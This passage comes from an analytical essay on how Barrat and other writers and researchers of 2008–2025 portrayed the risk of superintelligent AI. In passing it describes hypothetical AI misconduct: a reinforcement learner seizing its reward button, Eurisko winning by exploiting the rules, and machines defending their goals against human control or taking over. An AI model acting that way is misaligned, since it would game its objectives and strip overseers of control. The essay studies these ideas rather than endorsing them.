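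All this fits either a secret AGI project or a search company that used a lot of ordinary AI. Goertzel, the circle's best-known AGI builder, had visited Google and talked with Norvig, and he doubted that the project existed. So Barrat did not simply pick up his suspicion from the circle. Norvig's public statements also cast doubt on the project. He gave a keynote at the Singularity Summit in September 2007, and *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), a blog report written that day, describes him as extremely pragmatic and averse to long shots. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interesting Peter Norvig interview* took the same talk to mean that Google was definitely not working on AGI.

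Norvig and Barrat may each have been partly right. Ng's project was a serious attempt to make neural networks much larger, and people who hoped for AGI worked on it, but Google presented it as research into better learning software. Whether it counts as "an AGI project" depends on whether one judges it by the researchers' hopes or by what Google had asked them to build.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, less than four months after the book came out. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence* gives the price as $400 million. DeepMind's founders had set out to build AGI, so the purchase gave Google an AGI project, and Barrat had been right to watch the company. But the purchase does not show that Norvig had misled anyone. A company might buy DeepMind to strengthen a secret AGI laboratory or because it had nothing similar. The purchase would be evidence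 against Norvig only if companies with secret laboratories were more likely to buy DeepMind, and there is no obvious reason to think they were.

### The AAAI panel

Barrat could have found a very different view of the danger among leading AI researchers. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AI association AAAI, convened a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Ng. The members talked by e-mail and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

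Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report does not give that explanation, so it contains no argument that Good or Yudkowsky could have answered. It is therefore weak evidence that the senior researchers were right, though it is useful evidence of what they believed.

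The panel worried about other things, including privacy, legal liability when an autonomous system causes harm, and machines that appear to have feelings. Its members also imagined malicious software that would learn about individual people over a long period and then act against them. They called for systems that could explain their reasoning, and for better methods of understanding and verifying everything a complex program might do. Barrat raises the same problem when he calls neural networks black boxes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

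None of this was hard to find. AAAI links to 2009 New York Times coverage, and the report appeared again in 2012 as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* in the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later recalled in a set of slides that in 2009 its members had thought developments in AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)". That progress came largely from deep learning. The panel's members had judged the danger partly by the pace of their own field, which many of them found disappointing. If Barrat had interviewed them for his book, they would probably have told him not to worry, though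 some would have answered differently by 2014.

### Kruel's e-mails

Starting in 2011, Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong, tried roughly what Barrat's critics might have wanted by e-mailing well-known AI researchers to ask about the risks. He wrote to people with many citations or a good reputation, people he found by searching for technical terms, and people his readers suggested. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviews. Of the 27 people whose answers were detailed enough for a later data set, ten were AGI researchers and 13 worked on other kinds of AI, a much broader mix than at Goertzel's conferences. Twenty people gave full forecasts, and their median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035.

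Most of them did not find extinction plausible. Kruel asked how likely it would be if somebody built a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe, the case that Yudkowsky feared. Brandon Rohrer put the chance below 1 per cent and Paul Cohen near zero. Pat Hayes answered "Zero" and called the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer, an exception, was certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

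Many of the people Kruel wrote to never replied, and some asked him not to publish their answers. He paraphrased four answers without names in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. One expert thought the Singularity Institute's people were well-meaning and highly intelligent but naive about the nature of thinking. Another feared that people would depend on AI and lose their mental abilities, as drivers with satellite navigation forget how to read maps.

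The e-mails made some of Kruel's readers uneasy. One warned him that unsolicited questions from laymen could put researchers off the whole subject, and said Bostrom's academic book would be available the next year, though it took three more years to appear. The warning was understandable, but such warnings from people sympathetic to the cause could also discourage the wider search that would have tested their ideas.

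### Schmidhuber, Legg and Arel

Some researchers were calmer about AI than those closest to deep learning. Schmidhuber told Kruel in June 2011 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "low for the next few months." Asked whether a machine might improve itself to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days, he thought this quite likely in the next few decades, because some of his own work was "almost there".

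He was referring to his Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will help it to achieve its goal. It can begin with a search method by Marcus Hutter, which solves any well-defined problem almost as quickly as the best program that provably solves it. If the best program takes time *t*, Hutter's method takes at most about

(1 + *ε*) × *t* + *c*,

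where *ε* is as small as one likes and *c* does not depend on the size of the particular problem. In practice *c* ruins the method, because the search has to work through possible proofs in order of length. If the proof it needs is 1,000 bits long, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, candidates. A computer that checked a trillion of them a second would need 10²⁸⁹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Schmidhuber acknowledged this "ominous" slowdown but expected practical versions soon.

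Although Schmidhuber was a pioneer of neural networks, his Gödel machine is much closer to the Busy Child of Barrat's opening scene than to the Toronto network. If Barrat had interviewed him, he would have heard support for that scene and an objection to Yudkowsky's remedy, Friendly AI. Schmidhuber thought attempts to ensure that only provably friendly machines would exist "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published a working recipe, many users would give their machines many different goals, and the machines best at gaining resources would win. That prediction is closer to Good's late autobiography, which compared people to lemmings, than to Friendly AI.

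Legg answered Kruel in 2011 too, a year after DeepMind was formed, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. Asked about human extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He was apparently sincere, since TIME reports that he later raised the risks of AGI with DeepMind job applicants.

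He described the route to superintelligence differently from Barrat. He expected the people who had built a human-level machine to scale it up well beyond human ability before it began to improve itself. Self-improvement might then be very fast, or it might be impossible, because even an ideal algorithm could gain less and less from additional computing power. He also saw a "chicken and egg" problem in making AI safe before building it. Some theoretical questions could be worth studying early, but he thought abstract analysis would be very shaky until researchers had a concrete understanding of what AGI was.

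Like DeepMind, Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was working towards AGI by combining deep learning for perception with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) for decisions. His chapter on this approach appeared in a 2012 book that Goertzel co-edited. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, the collection that reprinted the AAAI panel's report, he argued that if reinforcement learning is the foundation of AGI, an adversarial relationship with humans is inevitable.

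A small example shows why rewards might lead to conflict. A reinforcement learner tries to maximise

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where each *r* is the reward at one step and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose *γ* is 0.99, and people press a button that gives the machine a reward of 1 at half of the steps, on average. The total comes to 50. If the machine could seize the button and press it at every step, the total would be 100, so it would gain by seizing the button unless the attempt cost it more than 50. "Inevitable" is still too strong. A trained network may never perform this calculation, because it may have learned only habits that brought rewards in the past, and none of those habits need involve the button.

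| Source | How superintelligence might arrive | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Sceptical of an intelligence explosion | Large-scale loss of control unlikely |
| Nils Nilsson, AI pioneer at Stanford | 90% chance within five years of human-level AI | 0.01% chance of extinction this century |
| Schmidhuber | Rapid self-improvement likely within decades | Provably friendly AI for everyone "doomed" |
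| Legg | People scale the machine up first | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" soon after human-level AI |
| Arel | Deep learning combined with rewards | Conflict with humans "inevitable" |

Nilsson, another of Kruel's respondents, accepted most of Good's argument but put the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand. People can therefore agree on how machines will become superintelligent and still differ in how worried they are.

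If Barrat had searched more widely for sources, the AAAI panel and most of Kruel's respondents would have lowered the book's level of alarm, while Legg and Arel would have kept it about the same. A wider search would more reliably have changed the book's explanation of how the danger would arise. Legg would have described a team of engineers with more computers instead of a machine that rewrites itself alone, and Arel would have described a reward signal instead of a programmed goal.

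But these changes would not have removed the goal-seeking machine at the centre of Omohundro's theory. Legg and Hutter had defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*),

which adds up the total reward *V* that the agent can expect in every possible environment *μ*. Simple environments count for more, because *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Barrat told his 2017 interviewer that he liked to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a variety of novel environments and to learn, which is almost the same definition. So at least one co-founder of DeepMind pictured an intelligent machine in much the same way as the theorists Barrat had interviewed.

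The 2017 interview also shows that Barrat became more worried about time once he knew about deep learning. He moved AGI to an earlier date, about 2030 and perhaps as early as 2025. He kept Good's intelligence explosion as his explanation and fitted deep learning into it, saying it was fairly easy to imagine software that programs itself growing out of neural networks and reinforcement learning.

The book might have been better if he had asked why informed people disagreed so much. The reviewer at the Bayesian Investor Blog called him "insufficiently curious" about this and complained that he dismissed critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. Hayes and Legg both knew a great deal about AI, yet within about a year of each other, Hayes put the risk at zero and Legg put it at up to 50 per cent.

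## Other authors of 2014–2015, and Barrat's second book

Other popular writers could have asked why informed people disagreed so much. Calum Chace, Martin Ford and John Markoff all published books in 2015 that discuss superintelligence. Chace worked mainly from books and papers, Ford from published sources and his own years in the software business, and Markoff from decades of newspaper reporting. They therefore relied on the circle to very different degrees.

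### Chace and the circle's literature

Calum Chace's *Surviving AI* is the closest of the three to Barrat's book in both subject and sources. It is more a guide to other people's arguments than a work of reporting. In a comment on Chace's website, *Surviving AI synopsis*, the philosopher John Danaher wrote that the book fills a gap between difficult academic writing such as Bostrom's and the warnings of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking in the press.

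Much of Chace's vocabulary comes from the circle. He divides the book into parts on narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence and "friendly" AI, the last of which is Yudkowsky's term. According to a reader's notes on *Surviving AI* at sive.rs, he defines intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is almost word for word Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition. Because this definition describes an intelligent machine as an agent with goals, a reader who accepts it has accepted part of Omohundro's theory of drives before Chace discusses the danger.

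Chace told Five Books that a machine as clever as a human would go on improving and "quickly" become thousands or millions of times cleverer than anyone alive. This is Good's argument with an added claim about speed, which Chace did not explain in that answer. He was more hopeful than Barrat because he thought such a machine could solve many human problems. He also discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Barrat's book in the Singularity Weblog interview *Calum Chace on Surviving AI*. Nikola Danaylov, who runs that site, had also interviewed Barrat.

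Several people in the circle praised the book. Goodreads quotes Jaan Tallinn and Ben Goertzel, and Walmart quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked at Bostrom's institute before he ran a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Their praise suggests that Chace had described the danger in terms both sides of the circle's quarrel could accept, though it doesn't show whom he consulted. Goertzel had attacked the Scary Idea, while Tallinn gave money to the institute that promoted it.

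### Ford, before and after his interviews

Ford (2015), in *Rise of the Robots*, gives superintelligence and the Singularity one chapter of 20 pages, about 7 per cent of the book. He opens it with a warning that Hawking published in the Independent in May 2014 with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. So Ford starts with scientists much better known than anyone at MIRI, though Tegmark had just founded an institute on such risks with Tallinn and others. For an estimate of when AGI would arrive, Ford relies on Barrat and describes the AGI-11 poll as a survey of about two hundred researchers, although only 60 people had answered it.

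Ford also quotes sceptics, including the linguist Noam Chomsky, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Chomsky had called the Singularity science fiction in an interview with Danaylov. None of the three had made a career of building learning machines, so they could not tell Ford much about how far the new methods might go.

His own argument for rapid change is about computer chips. He asks the reader to imagine a car that starts at 5 miles per hour and doubles its speed 27 times, roughly the number of times computing power had doubled since 1958. It ends up at

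5 × 2²⁷ = 671 million miles per hour.

This is just over the speed of light, so no car could complete the last doubling. The example shows how far repeated doubling can go and why it has to stop. It differs from Barrat's opening story because people designed each generation of chips. The industry took about 55 years to achieve those 27 doublings, while the Busy Child, improving by 3 per cent every twelve minutes, would need less than five and a half days. Ford's example therefore offers little support for Barrat's timescale.

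Three years later, Ford interviewed people for his own book, *Architects of Intelligence*, and asked each of them by what year AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Most of those who answered did not want to be named with their dates, according to an extract from the publisher, Packt. The two who agreed to be named gave the earliest and latest dates. Ray Kurzweil chose 2029 and Rodney Brooks chose 2200. Barrat had found both men casually optimistic when he interviewed them in 2000.

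Ford's 18 answers averaged 2099, more than sixty years later than the likely median at AGI-11. His group included several leaders of deep learning, so he had better technical sources, but their date was not obviously more accurate, since the large 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a combined forecast of 2047.

### Markoff's access

Markoff did not need Michael Vassar or anyone else to introduce him to AI researchers. He had covered technology for the New York Times for almost three decades, according to Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016). He reported on the AAAI panel in July 2009, and in November 2012, less than a year before Barrat's book came out, he published an article on deep learning that quoted Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton was evidently willing to talk to a journalist, though perhaps more willing to talk to a well-known New York Times reporter than to a filmmaker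 writing his first book on AI.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Markoff follows Hinton, Yann LeCun and Terrence Sejnowski through the years when most of the field had lost interest in neural networks. He knew their work directly and had little need of Barrat or MIRI to explain AI to him. He writes much less about superintelligence than Barrat does and puts more responsibility on engineers. In its description of the book on Goodreads, the publisher urges robot designers to consider the consequences of their work. Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, reviewed the book together with *The Technological Singularity* by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, under a headline about whether AI threatens humankind.

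Markoff's example is weak evidence that writers who know AI researchers worry less about a takeover. He had set out to write about engineers and their choices, a subject that would have led him to different people whatever he thought of the danger. A fairer comparison needs a writer who took on Bostrom's subject and also had Markoff's kind of access to researchers.

### Khatchadourian hears both sides

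Raffi Khatchadourian, a staff writer at The New Yorker, visited the institute at Oxford for *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), his profile of Bostrom. He also spoke to at least nine AI researchers: Hinton, Russell, Eric Horvitz, Bart Selman, David McAllester, Tom Mitchell, Tomaso Poggio, Oren Etzioni and Edward Feigenbaum. Horvitz, Selman and McAllester were connected, since all three had taken part in the AAAI panel. But the nine researchers had no stake in Bostrom's argument, and most of them doubted at least part of it.

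He also traced the origins of these ideas. In the 1990s Bostrom, his colleague Anders Sandberg and the main founder of the Singularity Institute all belonged to an online discussion group run by the Extropians, a libertarian movement that hoped technology would abolish disease and death. The Extropians wanted people to build superintelligence. This makes the agreement between Oxford and California less impressive, because the two organisations did not reach their views separately. The argument could still be right, and the members had changed their minds about the danger after first hoping for the technology.

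The worry was older than the Extropians. Khatchadourian quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control eventually. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought a machine could not be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wanted people to keep a computer's goals in line with their own, though he doubted this would be hard. AI researchers later gave up on building a whole mind and divided the work into smaller problems such as vision and speech. Khatchadourian argues that this left outsiders free to imagine what a complete machine would be like. If he is right, Barrat found so few specialists on superintelligence partly because AI researchers had abandoned the subject.

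Horvitz had been a friend of I. J. Good and remembered Good calling many of his own ideas "partly baked". Horvitz was amused to see people outside the field study Good's essay like a Bible, but he still thought researchers should look for possible bad outcomes, even improbable ones. McAllester, who led the AAAI group on long-term questions, was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for fifty years. Even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable in most kinds of engineering. The panel's public report had described only general scepticism, so these interviews gave readers a better idea of what its members thought.

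### Experts on how soon AI would arrive

Much of the disagreement was about time. Feigenbaum said that AI was "eons away" and that talking about its dangers so early was ridiculous. Etzioni accepted that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, but he said no responsible person expected anything like AI within five to ten years. Khatchadourian gave 2050 as the median date for human-level AI in Bostrom's poll, but that was the median for the most-cited researchers, not for the whole sample.

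In October 2014 Poggio, of MIT, said that describing the content of a picture would be one of the hardest tasks for a machine and would need at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that could write captions, including one about two pizzas on top of a stove. Poggio replied that the network merely linked objects with words and did not understand the picture, but he conceded that human intelligence might be the same kind of thing.

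Mitchell, who held a chair in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, explained why dates were so hard to give. AI is very far away if the brain depends on a million separate tricks that evolution found one by one, but if it depends on something like 23 general mechanisms, researchers may already have most of them. At a rate of one discovery every two years, finding 23 mechanisms would take 46 years and finding a million would take two million years. Deep learning had made the smaller number more believable, since nobody had needed a million tricks to make computer vision work fairly well. Mitchell no longer felt there were "gaping holes" in what researchers knew, though he said they lacked a good design for putting the pieces together.

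Russell preferred a story from physics, which he told to AI researchers as a warning that breakthroughs can happen overnight. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper the next day, was irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk. The story is a good reply to anyone who is sure that AI is far off, but it isn't evidence that AI is close, because plenty of experts have also promised machines that nobody managed to build.

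Bostrom argued that there was reason to worry even if progress was slow. Researchers might work for decades to reach the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then what he called the village idiot. The brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical, so the last step might be very small. People could therefore watch slow progress for years without alarm until they were one step from superintelligence. This argument doesn't depend on a machine that rewrites itself, or on steady gains of 3 per cent like the Busy Child's.

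Placing machines on a scale from mouse to genius assumes that they develop in the same order as animals and people. The machines of 2015 already gave reason to doubt this. Google's network had an error rate of 4.8 per cent on the standard ImageNet test, against about 5 per cent for people. DeepMind's system played some Atari games better than any human, yet Demis Hassabis told an audience at the Royal Society in London that it still failed at tasks requiring long-range planning or knowledge of the world. A machine with such uneven abilities has no single place on the scale. It might also alarm people earlier than Bostrom feared, because it would do some things astonishingly well while still doing others poorly.

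### What Hinton added

Hinton gave the main lecture at the same Royal Society meeting, and Khatchadourian found him talking to Bostrom at the end of the day. Hinton did not expect AI before 2070 and placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked if he meant that AI would not be a force for good. Hinton said political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research in that case, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", a phrase close to one Robert Oppenheimer had used about the atomic bomb.

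Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents. A baby can control its mother because she is biologically prepared for it, he said, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He seemed about to say more when another scientist interrupted.

This was almost the argument that Barrat remembered hearing from Arthur C. Clarke, that the cleverest creatures steer the future. Hinton, one of the chief inventors of deep learning, therefore agreed with Clarke and the circle that a more intelligent machine would be hard to control. He disagreed with the circle about timing, on which the circle has the better record. In 2023 he said he no longer thought that such machines were 30 to 50 years away, and he left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His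 fear of governments is almost absent from the Busy Child story, in which people are mostly the machine's victims.

Khatchadourian's access to working researchers let him give readers a range of dates, a history of the idea and a second danger, people misusing AI. But it barely changed how he explained the first danger. He still describes Bostrom's machine, which is flexible in its methods but fixed on its final goal. None of the researchers he quotes explains how training might give a network a goal that nobody intended.

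The nearest thing in the article is an example from Bostrom's book. Eurisko, a program from 1981, learned a naval war game by playing ten thousand matches. It won a national tournament with a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, using a strategy that allowed for losing most of them. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko was nowhere near superintelligent and had no goal of surviving, but it found a way to win within the rules that its opponents had not imagined. On this point at least, a philosopher's reading was more useful to Khatchadourian than his own interviews with the engineers.

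### Barrat's return to the subject

Barrat published a second book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, after the methods of Hinton and his colleagues had transformed the field. It came out on 16 September 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews. In the description on NetGalley, the publisher promises "interviews with AI pioneers" but doesn't name them. The phrase could equally mean Hinton or Omohundro, so it is not evidence that Barrat had finally interviewed the builders of deep learning.

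At least two people from the old network, Omohundro and Tallinn, endorsed the new book. Omohundro's theory of drives had been central in 2013. Tallinn has now endorsed both of Barrat's books and Chace's. His position is unusual because he funded research on the dangers of AI and, as an early investor in DeepMind, had also seen those dangers from inside the industry.

The descriptions and reviews of the second book make it possible to compare its argument with the first:

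| | *Our Final Invention* (2013) | *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An AGI that rewrites its own program | Generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other material |
| Why people lose control | The machine defends its goal | Companies rely on systems they don't fully understand |
| What drives development | Companies and governments trying to build AGI | Fierce competition between large technology companies |
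| Size of the gap | A thousand times human intelligence | A million times human intelligence |
| Nearer dangers | Malicious software | False answers, bias, surveillance and military use |
| Final danger | Human extinction | Human extinction |

The ending has hardly changed. Publishers Weekly calls the second book bleak and reports Barrat's view that a superintelligence would probably take steps to destroy humanity. The figure of a million is no more meaningful than the earlier thousand, and it is a smaller escalation than it looks. A million is a thousand times a thousand, so the Busy Child would need only twice as many rewrites to reach it, 468 instead of 234, and these would take four days instead of two.

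The explanation of why people might lose control has changed more. Barrat begins *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 summary of the second book, with generative AI. He calls it a "black box" and writes that even the experts who build the models don't fully understand how the models arrive at their answers. In 2013 he had used the same phrase for neural networks, but in a chapter about Good's life, well after the opening story about the machine.

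### New systems or new sources

Barrat had the idea of the black box long before he wrote the second book, so it need not have come from a new source. The technology, however, had changed. In 2013 a general reader had to take his word that neural networks were hard to understand. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, anyone could ask a neural network a question and get a fluent, false answer that its makers had not intended. By his 2017 interview, deep learning had already changed Barrat's estimate of when AGI would arrive, which also suggests that new systems mattered more than new advisers.

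New sources probably account for the longer list of present harms. Playaway's fuller description mentions racial and gender bias, repressive surveillance in the United States, India and China's Uyghur region, and the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza. These were never the main concerns of MIRI or Bostrom's institute. Civil rights researchers, journalists and human rights organisations had done most of the work on them, and Barrat must have read some of it, whoever he interviewed.

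These harms do not fit easily with the threat of superintelligence, because it is unclear why anyone should expect systems that make so many mistakes to take over the world. The same description claims that only about 5 per cent of American businesses use AI, because they know about its failings. That figure was out of date by the time the book appeared, when Census Bureau surveys put the share at around 9 per cent. Businesses can also have many other reasons for not using AI.

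Barrat could reasonably answer that the mistakes are evidence about control rather than ability. A company that can't stop a chatbot from inventing facts has not shown that it could control a much more capable successor. But he also needs a reason to think that generative AI will lead to a superintelligence, and chatbots' errors don't provide one. He relies instead, as he did in 2013, on the idea of machines that improve themselves.

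Kirkus Reviews reports that rivalry between the big technology companies drives the danger in Barrat's second book. This emphasis on competition comes from I. J. Good, who blamed competition between countries in the autobiography that Barrat quoted in 2013. By 2025 Barrat could watch companies racing to release AI, and he gave Good's explanation much more weight, applying it to companies instead.

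## Endorsements, reviews and what readers took the danger to be

The circle also helped sell Barrat's first book, *Our Final Invention*. On the book's page, the publisher Macmillan prints praise from five named people, all with ties to the circle. Michael Vassar, whom Barrat had interviewed at home, called it "A Silent Spring for the twenty-first century", after Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. The others included Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI; Jaan Tallinn, who gave it money; and Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees.

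The fifth, Bill Hibbard, had a more awkward tie. In 2008 Yudkowsky had attacked Hibbard's proposal to train machines on human smiles, but the Singularity Institute still gave Hibbard its prize for the best safety paper at the 2012 AGI conference.

Publishers usually ask for praise from people who know the subject and are likely to be kind. These five could judge whether Barrat had explained the argument accurately, and their praise is good evidence that he had. It is much weaker evidence that the argument was right, because several of them had promoted it or funded others who did.

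Macmillan's page carries twelve quotations. In one, the writer promises that the book will keep readers wide awake, but the page credits only the technology site Singularity Hub. The quotation probably comes from a review there by Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director. If so, half of the quotations came from people with ties to the circle, and readers of the page could not have known that Helm's was one of them. The page also quotes Gary Marcus's article in The New Yorker but leaves out his doubts about the drives.

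### MIRI's part in the launch

MIRI held a launch party in September 2013. About 75 people came, most of them close friends of MIRI. The staff had invited several major journalists, but no major press story followed. In its October newsletter, MIRI (2013) called the book the best yet on its subject and asked readers to post a quick review on Amazon.

Muehlhauser and Helm both reviewed the book, and MIRI tracked the results. Muehlhauser's review, on Ray Kurzweil's website, had about 8,500 page views in a month and led to at least 20 purchases. Helm's led to at least 60 by early January. These are the only sales anyone has publicly traced to a cause, and the publisher does not seem to have released a total.

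MIRI did not think such efforts had achieved much. In its review of the year's outreach, it reported that when people first did something useful for its mission, such as giving money, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had become involved. The most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. Barrat's book had been out for only three months, so it had had little time to bring people to MIRI. Muehlhauser's question also missed general readers who became worried but did nothing to help MIRI.

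### Baum's disclosure

Seth Baum's review on Scientific American's guest blog reached a wider public, and Yahoo News reprinted it, according to GCRI's *New Review Of AI Risk Book Our Final Invention*. Baum disclosed near the top that he had ties to Barrat and MIRI, that Barrat had sent him a free copy in the hope of a review, and that the book cited his research. He admitted that this gave him "some incentive to say nice things".

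Baum praised Barrat's book but also gave readers reasons to doubt it. He told them that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover, and that even AGI researchers disagreed about what would happen and when. He compared AI with climate change in the 1970s and 1980s, when few scientists were worried, but pointed out that AI had no scientific consensus behind it. Barrat was convinced that trouble was coming, but Baum wrote, "I'm not so sure." He still thought a major AI event was much more probable than a major asteroid impact, and that this was enough to justify a serious effort.

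Baum mainly criticized the book for being weak on solutions. He counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do, and suggested that a ban on high-frequency trading might be a good place to start. A reader who didn't know about Baum's ties would still have learned more about expert opinion from his review than from most reviews by people without such ties.

### Reviewers outside the circle

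Several reviewers had no obvious connection with MIRI or Oxford. Kirkus Reviews (2013) did not name its reviewer, so readers cannot check for a connection. Matt Miller, a Washington Post columnist, had interviewed Barrat for his podcast before writing *Artificial intelligence* (2013), but he had come to the subject through one of Kurzweil's books. Ronald Bailey, who wrote *Is Skynet Inevitable?* for Reason, had reported on the Singularity Summit in 2007 and knew the debate. John Walker, a co-founder of the software company Autodesk, reviewed the book in the *Reading List* (2013) on his own website, Fourmilab. James C. Banks, a writer in New York, wrote *Man vs. Machine* for the Washington Examiner. Reviews also appeared in Science News and the New York Journal of Books. Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in a US Air Force journal, discussed Barrat together with Kurzweil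 and Bostrom.

The reviewers described the danger in different ways:

| Reviewer | Danger described | Known tie to the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Baum | A machine that follows its instructions too literally | Adviser to MIRI |
| Kirkus Reviews | A superintelligence that ignores human interests | Reviewer unnamed |
| Science News | A self-aware machine that rejects human control | None |
| New York Journal of Books | Harm as a side effect of a machine's goals | None |
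| Miller | Runaway self-improvement and a military arms race | None |
| Bailey | A machine that attacks people to protect itself or to use their atoms | Had reported on the Summit |
| Walker | An indifferent machine, and a race to build it first | None |
| Banks | An amoral machine that copies itself without stopping | None |
| Berke | A killing machine, or one that uses up the planet | None |

Most reviewers understood that a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. Bailey and Walker both quoted Yudkowsky's line about atoms. Omohundro and Yudkowsky's explanation therefore reached newspaper and magazine readers largely intact, through a filmmaker and then through reviewers, most of whom had never met either man.

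Some reviews changed the account of the danger. Bailey introduced it as Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate people because it fears them, but then explained the drives correctly. Science News wrote that a self-aware machine "would not be interested in remaining under human control", which suggests a human wish for independence. Kirkus wrote that no superintelligence was likely to defer to human interests "whether or not" its designers made it friendly. Yudkowsky based his whole programme on the opposite view, that a machine with the right goals would be safe.

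Barrat's own wording encouraged the first two of these readings, although Yudkowsky, the source at the centre of the circle, had warned him against the version of the story that some reviewers later took from the book. On page 62, Yudkowsky tells him that "AI does not work like you do" and that he has imagined a human emotion and assumed a superintelligence would share it.

The idea of a military danger came less from the circle than from Barrat's own reporting on DARPA and other government funders. Miller wrote that the Pentagon and China had already begun a quiet arms race, and he wanted President Obama to set up a commission on AI. Bailey argued that DARPA's money made a weapon more likely than a friendly machine. Barrat also discussed malicious software at some length, but none of the nine reviewers treated cyberattack as the main danger. None of them described a neural network that learns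 the wrong goal from its training, which is unsurprising because Barrat had not described one.

Reviewers disagreed about how certain Barrat was of catastrophe. Bailey wrote that Barrat considered Skynet "practically inevitable", while the New York Journal of Books found the book balanced and said it did not forecast an inevitable catastrophe. In his first chapter, Barrat calls extinction likely unless people prepare with great care. Bailey left out the condition, and the New York Journal of Books played down the likelihood.

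They also differed over whose views the book represented. A reader commenting on LessWrong under *Upcoming book* saw it as a decent summary of the arguments of MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Miller told Washington Post readers that it recorded the views of "a number of top AI researchers and observers". He named Tallinn and Rees to show that people worried about AI were not cranks. Both were serious people, but neither was an AI researcher, and Tallinn was already helping to promote the book.

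### Objections from reviewers

Banks questioned the word "intelligence" on philosophical grounds. He argued that machines borrow their purposes from people, so a robot would avoid a hot oven only if a person had told it to. This was already out of date in 2013, because a robot penalized whenever its sensors overheat can learn to avoid ovens that no programmer mentioned. Banks was right that the purpose begins with people, since a person still has to choose the penalty, but the machine may learn to serve that purpose in ways people did not foresee.

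His review also confirms that Barrat interviewed Richard Granger, the Dartmouth brain researcher and one of the few working researchers in the book with no tie to the circle. Barrat asked him how a computer without senses could reach human intelligence, and Granger answered that Helen Keller had managed it. Banks was unimpressed by the answer, because Keller could still touch, taste and smell.

Walker had programmed computers since the 1960s and had heard too many promises. He recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence would exist within three to eight years. He also pointed out that Barrat had wrongly credited Newton with the second law of thermodynamics. But he had watched computers learn to read printed text, translate and play grandmaster chess, which he attributed mostly to greater computing power. He considered human-level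 intelligence "not implausible" if that power kept growing exponentially, and he found it hard to see why an intelligence explosion would not follow.

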